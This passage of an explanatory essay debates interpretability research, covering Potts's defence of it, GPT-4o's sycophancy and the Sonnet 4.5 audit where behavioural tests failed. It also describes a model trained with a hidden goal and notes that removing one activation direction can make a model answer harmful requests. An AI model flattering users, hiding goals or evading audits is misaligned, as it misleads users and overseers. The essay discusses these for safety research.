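Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for more interpretability research in April 2025. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They reply that an MRI shows which areas of a brain are active but doesn't trace a thought from neuron to neuron. On that reading, probes and activation descriptions are closer to Amodei's goal than circuits are. It is too early to judge his forecast, because that period hasn't ended.

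Chris Potts was sceptical of Cammarata's claims about readable neurons, but he defends the wider project of interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Complete access to a network does make it possible to run almost any experiment, but the experiments can still take a lot of work. A model that searches the web or works with other agents is also no longer a closed system.

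Potts also argues that interpretability has already improved AI models. For instance, research on induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Many of his other examples depend on a broad definition of interpretability that includes informal study of how networks behave, so they provide little evidence about the value of full circuits.

Potts concedes that safety is the weakest part of his case. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from its behaviour, looked for the causes informally, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no circuit played a part. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term,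 because he expects such tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise. His position implies that developers don't need circuits yet but may not have time to develop the methods once they do. The Sonnet 4.5 audit soon afterwards was an early example of behavioural tests failing, though a steering vector was enough to expose the problem.

### Can scoring by results crowd out understanding?

Some critics make the opposite objection to the pragmatic approach. They argue that looking inside a model takes extra work, and that if the result has to beat a simple method that skips this work, it will often lose. In their view, researchers then keep the projects that improve a score, drop those that only teach people something about the model, and may end up with tools that are slower than ordinary engineering and explain little. They cite activation descriptions, which help in audits even though nobody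 can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the text.

Google DeepMind replies that understanding can itself be the task. In one exercise, a team trained a model to have a hidden goal, and researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. A claim about a mechanism can also lead to a prediction that others can test. For instance, if a single direction in the activations controls refusal, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests. Correct explanations do better on these tests, whereas the team's earlier reconstruction scores could improve for months without anyone understanding the model better.

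This answers the complaint that scores and understanding must conflict, but not the concern about time. Circuit research may need years of work on methods before it can beat a steering vector at anything practical, and a team that expects signs of success within two weeks is unlikely to start. Lindsey's practice suggests a compromise. According to Google DeepMind's post, he finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful while exploring. The post describes his team as unusually good at this kind of research, partly because it can study new frontier models before almost anyone else. Researchers without that access have fewer chances to come across something important and a harder time justifying a long search.
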